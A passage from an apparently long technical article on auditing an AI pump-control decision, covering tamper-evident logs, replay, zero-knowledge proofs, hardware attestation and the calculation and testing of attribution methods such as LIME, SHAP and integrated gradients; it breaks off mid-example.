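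The software can also arrange the hashes in a tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the Merkle root, remains. One reading a minute makes 525,600 entries a year, but the auditor needs only 20 further hashes to check that the 02:10 entry belongs under the root. The utility can therefore disclose that entry and keep the rest of its operating data private. This eases a conflict that came up at NIST's workshop, where participants wanted to preserve records for investigators but also protect the sensitive information in them.

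### Replaying the stop

With those records, the auditor can replay the decision in five steps:

1. Check the 02:10 entry against the hash that the regulator holds.
2. Hash the weights file and the software, and compare both with the approved versions.
3. Convert the raw signal again. 13.2 milliamps gives 9.2 bar.
4. Run the network on 9.2 bar and 60 litres a second. The score is 1.4.
5. Compare the score with the threshold in force that night, which was 1, and with the logged command to the motor.

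A replay can fail even when everyone has been honest. The most common reason is probably that the stored data differ from what the network received. Data historians often save space by storing averages. If the pressure had been climbing and the historian kept only a ten-minute average of 8.2 bar, the network would score that average at 0.9 on replay, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that another program had stopped the pump.

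An update has a similar effect. If the utility raised the threshold to 1.5 in April because of the March stop and kept no record of the old value, a replay in May would leave the pump running. The utility can reliably prevent this by archiving every version of the model, the software and the settings, with the dates each was in use.

Computers also round numbers, so the order in which a program adds them can affect the total. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, because each 0.4 would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, split long sums into pieces and do not always add the pieces in the same order. *TOPLOC* (2025) lists the chip model, the version of the chip maker's software and the division of work among several chips as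 further causes of small differences, which can grow over a model's long sequence of computations.

Rounding differences hardly matter for the pump network. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so rounding would change a score of 1.4 only around the seventh digit, and the pump would stop either way. Rounding could change the decision only if the score were almost exactly at the threshold. The auditor and the utility can agree on a tolerance beforehand and treat scores within that distance of the threshold as undecidable by replay.

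Language models are much more sensitive to tiny differences because they choose one word fragment, or token, at a time, and each choice affects all the later ones. A single difference can therefore lead to a different answer. Participants in NIST's workshop described AI incidents as hard to reproduce because systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

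Engineers can remove most of this variation, but doing so restricts the choice of hardware or slows the computation. *EigenAI* (2026) recommends running the model on a single chip design. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), one existing remedy slows matrix multiplication, which is most of a model's work, by about 20% and still gives different results on different chip designs. In *Hawkeye* (2026), Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked out how several generations of NVIDIA chips round and in what order they add. An auditor can then repeat the multiplications on an ordinary processor, and the results matched exactly in all their tests. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* puts the slowdown at about a factor of ten, but an auditor with one disputed decision can usually wait.

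### Proving a score without revealing the weights

Replaying a decision requires the model's weights, and the AI Act does not clearly give even a market surveillance authority a right to access them. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider convince the auditor that its network gives 1.4 for these readings without revealing the weights.

The provider first commits to the model before the network goes into service. In the simplest scheme, the provider hashes the weights together with a secret random number and publishes the hash. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that the provider cannot later present other weights that fit it. Without the random number, a competitor could discover a small network's weights by hashing every plausible set until one matched.

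Next, the provider rewrites the network as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. With P for the pressure in tenths of a bar, the two-neuron network becomes:

100 × score = 5 × ReLU(P − 70) + 3 × ReLU(70 − q)

For P = 92 and q = 60, this gives 110 + 30 = 140, which is above the limit of 100, so the control system stops the pump. The readings and the result are public, while the 5, the 3 and the two 70s stay secret. ReLU is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the circuit usually includes a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the provider has to prove that the input and output of each ReLU step appear as a pair in the table.

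The arithmetic works modulo a large prime, so any total that reaches the prime starts again from zero. If the prime were only 101, the total of 140 would become 39, and the auditor would accept a proof that the pump should have kept running. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models that bounds every step of the computation to rule this out.

To make the proof, the provider runs the circuit, encodes the intermediate values in polynomials and commits to those as well. The auditor's software then checks the polynomials at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at no more than a million points, and a proof system can choose from more than 10³⁷ points, so a provider that cheated at any step would almost certainly fail the check. In practice, a hash of the provider's commitments determines the points, so the proof is a self-contained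 file that the auditor can check without the provider, even months later.

The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the score reveals. This gives the two-neuron network little protection, since anyone with a handful of readings and scores could work out its formula.

### What proofs cost for small networks

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built ZKMLOps, a framework that manages such proofs as part of an audit. They tested it on an Apple workstation with 48 GB of memory. The simplest model, a logistic regression with 110 parameters, took 0.61 seconds to prove and 0.16 seconds to verify with the open-source proof library ezkl. A small neural network for credit scoring, with 7,800 parameters, took 0.74 seconds to prove and 0.15 seconds to verify, and its proof was 21 kilobytes.

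The credit network is probably about as large as the full pump network. It runs in about seven millionths of a second without a proof, and proving a score takes roughly 100,000 times as long. At one reading a minute, the utility would still have time to prove every score, and the proofs would take up about 11 gigabytes a year. It would be more sensible to keep the committed inputs and prove only the scores that somebody questions. Scaramuzza and colleagues also estimated the overhead of a scheme that proves a random sample of decisions, which suits busy online services, but a sample of one in a thousand would almost certainly have missed the March stop.

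Their results for larger networks are harder to interpret. Five image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took just under eight seconds to prove, although the largest needed 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. They attribute this to ezkl padding circuits to a common size. The similar times are still surprising if every multiplication takes up space in the circuit. They also ran each classifier only once. In *NanoZK* (2026), ezkl could handle parts of a language model only up to a width of 512, because compiling the circuit beyond that exhausted 64 GB of memory. An operator should therefore test its own model before promising an auditor proofs.

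In ZKMLOps, the commitment covers the compiled circuit, the weights and the tables, so the provider cannot recalibrate the network without breaking the link to its earlier proofs. The proof applies to a version of the network that uses whole numbers, and its output can differ from the original's by up to one part in a thousand. For the pump, this difference could change the outcome only for scores between about 0.999 and 1.001.

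A larger problem is that the provider can commit to one network and run another. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap, and they compare such deception to Volkswagen's emissions software, which behaved differently under test. In the pump case, the provider could prove that the approved network outputs a stop command at 9.2 bar and 60 litres a second, and the log would show that the pump stopped. But an unapproved network might have output the same command. The auditor needs evidence from the controller itself to establish which network was running.

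A large quantum computer could break the cryptography behind ezkl's proofs, a risk that matters more the longer the evidence is needed. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this risk for a credit audit whose evidence has to last five to ten years. A water utility that keeps its pumps for decades may prefer proofs based only on hashes, which should resist such an attack but are larger and slower to check.

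### Proving that an explanation followed its method

The provider may also have to explain the score, and it could run the explanation on a different model or choose settings that produce a favorable explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends zero-knowledge proofs to explanations. It uses LIME, a popular method that samples inputs near the real one and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. The proof shows that the provider ran LIME as declared, on the same committed model that made the prediction.

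LIME depends on random samples, and a provider that could choose them could influence the result. In ExpProof, the provider commits to one random number, the person asking for the explanation sends another, and the sum determines the samples. LIME also has to find the best-fitting formula. The provider does this outside the proof and proves only that no other formula could fit much better, which takes far less computation than finding the formula inside the proof.

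The neural networks had two layers of 16 neurons and 14 to 23 inputs, about the scale of a pump network with a dozen sensors. With 300 samples per explanation, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and verifying it took 0.12 seconds. A variant that first looks for the nearest input with a different outcome took nearly five minutes to prove. These proving times would be acceptable after an incident, but a controller could not wait that long before acting.

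Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can train a model to make biased predictions while its LIME explanations look innocent. ExpProof would certify those explanations, because the provider would have computed them correctly. It would also certify LIME explanations that describe a network badly, since it proves that LIME was run correctly, not that its explanations are faithful to the network.

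They suggest that the provider should also prove how it trained the model. This is becoming feasible even for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that, on 512 tokens of text, the part of the work it covers took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took about two more minutes per billion parameters. A proof of training could establish that the pump network came from the declared data by the declared procedure, but it would not change the fact that the data contained no faulty sensors.

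### Large models

Control-room assistants run on language models, which are millions of times larger than the pump network. In April, Bicakci (2026) judged in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters were still computationally prohibitive. That judgment was out of date by November, because Solberg had taken only 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 32-billion-parameter model's processing of 4,096 tokens. A single processor core could check the proof in 19 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

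At public prices for GPU time, Solberg's proof costs 6.4 cents, so money is no longer the main obstacle for a single disputed answer. Secrecy is still an obstacle because the proof is not zero-knowledge, and secret weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. For now, it suits models whose weights are already public. The proof also takes up 135 megabytes.

FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. However, it covers stretches of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token of the reply. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a server normally needs to process the same prompt.

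Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, which at this scale can differ from the original's output. Solberg's version picks a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's does so at 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the test text. A power company that ran its assistant on ordinary software could therefore be unable to prove an answer the assistant really gave. To avoid this, the company would have to run the whole-number version in the control room from the start, and test that version for accuracy.

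Song proposes to prove the ordinary computation instead, by checking randomly chosen pieces of it against limits on rounding error. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work every time and still pass. That may be tolerable for a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but it is a poor guarantee for advice on a power grid. Stricter settings require more computation. The proposal comes from a single independent researcher. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

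### Attestation by hardware

Because of the deployment gap, auditors need evidence of which program was running, and some processors can supply it. These processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor hashes its code and configuration. To check the machine, an auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The auditor verifies the signature, compares the hash with the approved one, and rules out an old report by checking that the number is the one just sent.

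Bicakci applies this to software that scores research grant applications. For each one, the protected area signs a timestamped record that links the hash of the input, the identity of the model and the output. It could sign such a record for the pump network every minute, and the auditor would then know that the approved network had computed the score of 1.4. The processor hashes only what it loads at the start, so the design must also prevent the program from fetching new weights later.

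Attestation takes far less computation than proof. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal running time for two image classifiers under attestation, compared with about 100,000 times for their own proofs. But attestation requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer, its internal code and its resistance to attacks that extract secrets from physical signs such as timing. A flaw in any of these could let someone forge a record. A zero-knowledge proof requires trust in well-studied mathematics and in the proof software, which Scaramuzza and colleagues assume to be correct. They recommend using both, with a proof to cover the computation and attestation to cover the running machine.

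Utilities may lack suitable hardware. Bicakci's examples are protected areas in processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, but the small controller beside a pump may have nothing comparable. The utility could move the model to a server, but the pump would then depend on its link to the server, which can also fail.

### Correct computation on a false reading

Every check described here would have passed in the pump case. The log is genuine, the replay gives 1.4, the proof verifies, and the signature from the protected area is valid, even though the pressure never existed. Bicakci makes the same reservation about grants: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." The checks would also pass for a badly trained network, because a commitment binds the provider to the network's weights whether or not they are good.

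Building a signing key into the sensor would extend the protection to the instrument, so nobody could alter a reading undetected on its way to the controller. But the faulty gauge would still have signed its reading of 9.2 bar, and a saboteur who tampered with the gauge itself would also get valid signatures.

A second gauge at the pump outlet would have been more useful and needs no cryptography. If the utility had logged both readings, the 02:10 entry would have shown 9.2 bar next to 6.2, and the auditor could have seen from the log alone that one gauge was wrong.

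## How post-hoc explanations are calculated and tested against the model

The log, the replay and the proof show the auditor that the approved network computed 1.4 from 9.2 bar and 60 litres a second, but not how much each reading mattered. To answer that, the provider offers its chart, a post-hoc explanation that a separate program computed after the stop. The chart is an attribution, which scores each input's share in the output. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are widely used ways to compute attributions. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. All these methods compare the actual readings with others that the network might have received. Somebody has to choose those other readings, and the choice can change the explanation completely.

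### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that an outsider can run, even if the weights are secret. It finds a short weighted sum that behaves much like the model near one decision. For the pump network, the calculation would go like this:

1. Treat each sensor as a switch. "On" keeps its actual reading, and "off" replaces that reading with a normal one.
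2. Turn switches off at random to make many variants of the 02:10 readings, and run the network on each.
3. Give more weight to the variants that are closer to the actual readings.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the switches to the network's scores, using no more than a set number of sensors.

The weights in that sum are the attribution. Two sensors give only four variants. If 6 bar and 80 litres a second count as normal, the score is 1.4 with both actual readings, 1.1 with only the actual pressure, 0.3 with only the actual flow, and 0 with neither. Weights of 1.1 for pressure and 0.3 for flow match all four scores, so LIME gives the same result the auditor got by hand.

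The user decides what "off" means, how many variants to run, how many sensors may appear in the sum, and how quickly a variant's weight falls with its distance from the real input (the kernel width). Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model's output bends sharply even close to the decision, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They suggest measuring how much the sum differs from the sampled outputs and showing the user that figure. An auditor who receives a LIME chart without it should ask for it, since it takes almost no extra computation. Small models can be explained quickly. With 5,000 samples, explaining a model made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

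### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the difference between the actual output and the output at a baseline, the reference input. To find an input's share, start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and note how much the output changes when this input's turn comes. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average. The formula for input i is:

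share of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. A dozen sensors give 4,096 sets, which a small network can evaluate in well under a second. A hundred inputs give more than 10³⁰ sets, so software has to use a sample of them.

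Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on the Shapley value formula. They wanted the scores to add up to the model's output, a missing input to score zero, and an input's score never to fall when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. They also found that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by rule of thumb, can violate the first or third property. Their Kernel SHAP method fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but uses weights that produce Shapley values.

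The proof of uniqueness applies only after the user has decided what a missing input means. A program cannot remove the pressure from the pump network's formula. It has to put another number there, and for the stop at 02:10 three reasonable choices give these shares:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Pressure's share | Flow's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bar, 80 litres a second (a normal day) | 0 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
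| 6.2 bar, 60 litres a second (normal for that hour) | 0.3 | +1.1 | 0 |
| 0 bar, 0 litres a second (no signal) | 2.1 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

The three rows show flow helping to stop the pump, making no difference, and counting strongly against stopping it. All three are correct because each uses a different baseline. A flow of 60 raises the score when compared with the higher daytime flow, but lowers it when compared with a flow of zero, which the network scores as much more dangerous. A chart that leaves out its baseline is therefore close to meaningless, and the provider's chart should have stated one.

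SHAP usually averages over many past readings instead of using a single baseline, so it needs a way to handle inputs that move together. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common approaches. The observational version fills in a missing reading from past moments that match the known readings, while the interventional version draws it from all past moments. Suppose a simpler network used only pressure, with a score of 0.5 × ReLU(p − 7). In half the minutes of its history, pressure was 6 bar and flow was 80 litres a second, and in the other half they were 9.2 bar and 60 litres a second. The average score would be 0.55. A minute at 9.2 bar and 60 litres a second scores 1.1, which leaves a difference of 0.55 to divide between pressure and flow.

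The interventional version gives all the credit to pressure. In the observational version, the flow of 60 implies a pressure of 9.2 bar, so the two inputs get 0.275 each, even though the network never uses flow. This would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the network computed. But the interventional version has to run the network on pairs such as 6 bar with 60 litres a second, which never occurred in that history. A real network may never have been tested on such pairs.

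### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. At 02:10, the gradient of the pump network's score was 0.5 per bar of pressure. Gradients are easy to compute, but they can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

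Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

share of i = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient for i along the line

In the pump case, with the daytime baseline, the pressure rises by 3.2 bar along the line. The pressure neuron outputs zero for the first 1 bar, so the gradient there is zero. For the other 2.2 bar the gradient is 0.5. The average gradient is about 0.344, and multiplying it by 3.2 gives pressure a share of 1.1. Flow falls by 20 litres a second, and its neuron responds only in the second half of the fall, which gives flow a share of 0.3. The shares always add up to the change in output, a property called completeness.

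To use integrated gradients, the user chooses a baseline and a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough, and advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero. The method also needs the network's gradients, so an outsider who can only submit readings and receive scores cannot use it directly.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when both use the same baseline. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and have actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the input that equals 1, because that input is the smaller one along the entire straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values split the output equally, because changing either input alone has no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated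 gradients, call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients was unique, and proves its uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. A provider can therefore cite mathematics for either method, but the mathematics does not settle which one suits an audit.

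### Counterfactual explanations

A program produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the nearest input on which the model gives the opposite result. It needs the actual readings, the target result, a list of the inputs that may change, and a measure of distance. It can simply try many nearby inputs and keep the closest one that gives the target result.

For the pump network, the program searches for readings with a score of 1 or less. If only the pressure may change, the answer is the 8.4 bar that the auditor already has. If only the flow may change, there is no answer, because the pressure term alone is 1.1, which is already above the limit. If both may change, 9.0 bar with 70 litres a second also keeps the pump running. Whether that is a smaller change than dropping to 8.4 bar depends on how many litres a second count as equal to one bar, which physics does not determine.

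*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that methods differ in what they treat as a minimal change, so one decision can have several valid counterfactuals. This lets a provider pick a convenient one. An auditor can reduce the problem by specifying in advance which inputs may change and asking for all the minimal counterfactuals instead of one.

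A counterfactual may also describe conditions that cannot occur in the plant, such as a pressure and a flow that the pump could never produce together. It is still accurate about the network, but it is of little use to an engineer who wants to know which real conditions would have prevented the stop.

### Two alarm rules with the same attribution

Even with the baseline fixed and no sampling error, an attribution can leave out what an auditor most needs to know. Suppose an alarm receives two signals, "abnormal flow" and "abnormal pressure", each either on (1) or off (0). Both are on, and the baseline is both off. The utility may have installed either of two rules:

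| Signals on | Alarm if both | Alarm if either |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Flow only | 0 | 1 |
| Pressure only | 0 | 1 |
| Flow and pressure | 1 | 1 |

Under "alarm if both", turning on flow first changes nothing, and turning on pressure then sets off the alarm, so flow contributes 0 and pressure 1. In the opposite order the contributions swap, so each signal averages 1/2. Under "alarm if either", the first signal turned on sets off the alarm and the second adds nothing, so each signal again averages 1/2. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the two Shapley values which rule was running.

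This happens because Shapley values split the signals' joint effect equally between them. Under "alarm if both", neither signal does anything alone and the pair adds 1, so each signal gets ½. Under "alarm if either", each signal alone adds 1, but the pair also adds only 1, not 2. The joint effect is therefore −1, and each signal's value falls from 1 to ½. A method that reported the joint effect separately would give 0 for each signal and +1 for the joint effect under the first rule, and 1 for each signal and −1 for the joint effect under the second. Charts usually show only one bar per input, so they don't show this difference.

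Integrated gradients needs formulas that also cover values between 0 and 1. With the natural choices, x × y for "both" and x + y − x × y for "either", each signal again gets 1/2 under both rules, so this method doesn't distinguish them either. LIME's result depends on the kernel width. If the width is so large that all four rows count equally, each signal gets a weight of 1/2 under both rules. If it is so small that the row with neither signal hardly counts, the weights approach 1 under "alarm if both" and 0 under "alarm if either". The chart for "alarm if either" would then be nearly blank even though the alarm had sounded.

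Counterfactuals distinguish the two rules, because clearing one signal stops the alarm under "alarm if both" but not under "alarm if either", where both must be cleared. Abductive explanations, the smallest sets of values that guarantee an output, also distinguish them. The difference matters for the repair. If a technician finds that the pressure gauge was faulty, replacing it would have prevented the alarm under "alarm if both". Under "alarm if either", low flow would have set off the alarm anyway, and would probably do so again the next night.

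### Testing by changing the inputs

Most tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model involve changing some inputs and comparing the model's response with what the auditor expected based on the explanation.

In a deletion test, the auditor replaces inputs with baseline values, starting with the input that has the highest attribution, and measures how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the actual values in the same order. With the daytime baseline, replacing the pump's pressure reading lowers the score from 1.4 to 0.3, and then replacing the flow lowers it to 0. A chart that ranked flow first would do worse on the deletion test, because the first replacement would lower the score only to 1.1.

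These tests also depend on the choice of baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the baseline strongly affects how deletion and insertion tests rank attribution methods. In the pump case, replacing the flow with 0 instead of 80 *raises* the score from 1.4 to 3.2. A provider that may choose the baseline for both the explanation and the test can use either choice to get a better result.

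The altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that scrambling an image's most important pixels may lower the score simply because the image has become strange. For a pump, the test might pair 9.2 bar with a flow that is impossible at that pressure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a condition to the usual definition of fidelity, under which an attribution must predict the effects of the changes. The model must also have been trained on inputs changed in the same way. A utility could meet this condition by training its network with readings missing at random. Such a network might also cope better with a broken gauge, which would have helped the hillside district more than the test would.

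Another way to avoid strange inputs is to remove the supposedly important inputs, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019 in a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). *Position* (2026) reports that many popular methods did no better than random at estimating importance, and that the ranking of methods varied from dataset to dataset. But retraining produces a different model. If the pump network were retrained without its outlet gauge, it might learn to rely on another sensor further along the main and remain just as accurate. The test would then suggest that the outlet gauge was unimportant, although the original network stopped the pump because of it.

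Two common measures test whether the top-ranked inputs were necessary and whether they were sufficient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives their usual names, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top inputs, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, and a small drop is good. For example, an explanation of the two-signal alarm might list only abnormal flow. Under "alarm if both", clearing the flow signal stops the alarm, so flow was necessary but not sufficient. Under "alarm if either", flow was sufficient but not necessary. A provider could report whichever result looked better, so an auditor should ask for both measures.

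A third measure, infidelity, compares the size of the changes that the attribution predicts with the size of the actual changes. If each signal has a share of 1/2, the attribution predicts that clearing one signal will halve the alarm's output. The output actually falls to 0 under one rule and stays at 1 under the other, so the prediction is off by 1/2 in both cases. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness as criteria that can give conflicting results for the same explanation. A fidelity result in an audit file is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

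Some providers may offer an easier check, that the shares add up to the change in output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods built to satisfy this property, called completeness, pass trivially. A pass shows that the arithmetic is correct, but the shares would add up under either alarm rule.

### Randomised weights and known answers

An explanation can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the model. Suppose the provider's program drew a bar for each sensor, with its height set by how far the reading was from the daytime value. At 02:10, pressure was 53% above 6 bar and flow was 25% below 80 litres a second, so pressure would get the taller bar. The program would draw the same chart for any model.

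Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. They replace the trained weights with random ones, either layer by layer or all at once, and compute the explanation again. If it hardly changes, it cannot depend much on the trained weights. In a related test, they train a model on the same data with shuffled labels and compare its explanations with those of the original model. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the findings counted against guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, two methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Both had done well on other measures.

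An explanation can change with the weights, and so pass the test, yet still describe them badly. Failing can also mislead, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data and the task. Its experiments trained models to respond to only one of several objects in an image. On this task, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. An auditor who uses the test should therefore run it on the provider's own network and sensor data rather than rely on a published list of methods that pass.

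Researchers can also build a model whose workings they know, such as the two-neuron pump network or the alarm rules, and check whether an explanation recovers those workings. This test measures fidelity directly for that model, but a method that succeeds on a simple formula may fail on a large network. Krishna, Han and colleagues point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that the true importance of each input is typically unknown in real uses.

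The known answer in such a test also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose the outlet gauge drifts with the temperature of the pump house, and the network has learned to use temperature to subtract the drift. Statisticians call temperature a suppressor in this case, because it has no connection with burst mains but helps correct another reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals can all give importance to suppressors, and it counts this as a defect. Giving temperature a share of the importance is correct if the auditor is asking what the network computed, but wrong if the auditor is asking which readings are signs of a burst.

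Comparing an explanation with an expert's opinion does not test fidelity. *Position* describes a benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which seven methods for highlighting chest X-rays all marked the relevant areas significantly less accurately than radiologists did. The methods may have misdescribed the models, or they may have accurately described models that relied on the wrong areas. In the pump case, engineers would agree that high pressure with low flow suggests a blockage, so a chart that highlighted both would seem right to them whether or not the network worked that way.

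### How often methods disagree

The choice of explanation method matters partly because different methods can explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. Almost none compared the raw scores, because LIME's weights and SHAP's shares are on different scales.

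They then ran six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, contains seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether a commercial risk score would be high. For a neural network on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. This network has only seven inputs and four layers of 50 to 100 neurons, which makes it fairly similar to what a pump controller might run. The methods disagreed even more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs.

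On news articles, where every word is an input, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of their 11 most important words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when the inputs were large patches of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels. Agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on how finely the input is divided. An auditor with 12 sensors is better off than one with 12,000 pixels, but the COMPAS results suggest that a short list of inputs doesn't guarantee agreement.

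The data scientists had no reliable way to choose. In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient × Input, a simpler method, in 7%. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, only two proposed measuring fidelity. The sample is small, but choosing by intuition is a particularly bad habit for auditors, because they are supposed to find cases where a model did something unexpected.

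A method's popularity is not a good guide to its quality either. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) compared nine methods on security tasks, including detecting anomalies in system logs. Methods that work backwards through the network, such as integrated gradients, identified relevant inputs better than the popular LIME and SHAP did. The paper also found that a method could do well on numerical tests while giving high importance to irrelevant inputs, so those tests alone could mislead.

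*GRANITE* (2026) traces some of the disagreement between methods to two choices in their definitions: how they fill in missing inputs and how they divide joint effects. The pump's baselines illustrate the first choice, and the two-signal alarm illustrates the second. If two charts differ because one used daytime flow as its baseline and the other used night-time flow, neither is wrong, and the auditor can resolve the conflict by deciding which comparison is relevant.

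*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) argues that when inputs are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The order of two such inputs is effectively random. Such inputs are common in plants, where two pressure sensors on the same main normally rise and fall together. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, though they had a computer check the proofs. It proposes averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. That may help an engineer who wants to know which sensors generally matter, but an average over several models does not explain what one approved network did at 02:10.

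Recent tests inside language models have also given modest results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied 116 features, which are internal patterns that researchers extract from a model's activity. It compared each feature's attribution with the effect of artificially strengthening that feature. SHAP's rank correlation with the size of the effects was 0.26 to 0.28, which is weak but better than chance. In the part of the study that used a linear model, SHAP's correlation with the *direction* of the effects was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, while the model's plain weights reached 0.41. Measured fidelity was also lower when the experimenters changed more of the text than the attribution covered. These figures do not transfer to a pump network, which is a very different kind of system, but they are a reason to test whether an attribution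 has the right sign before relying on it.

### Why an attribution can be no better than a guess

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on what people can infer from attributions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). Under two assumptions, a person who uses an attribution to infer how the model behaves, for instance whether a slightly lower pressure would have reduced the score, can do no better than random guessing in the worst case. More sampling or faster computers cannot remove this limit.

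One assumption is that the method is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. It is linear if the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME is not guaranteed to be complete. The other assumption is that the model could be any member of a moderately rich family, roughly one whose outputs can bend often enough as a continuous input changes. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

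One extra neuron in the pump network is enough to show why the theorem holds. Replace the pressure term, 0.5 × ReLU(p − 7), with this one:

ReLU(p − 7) − 2 × ReLU(p − 8.65)

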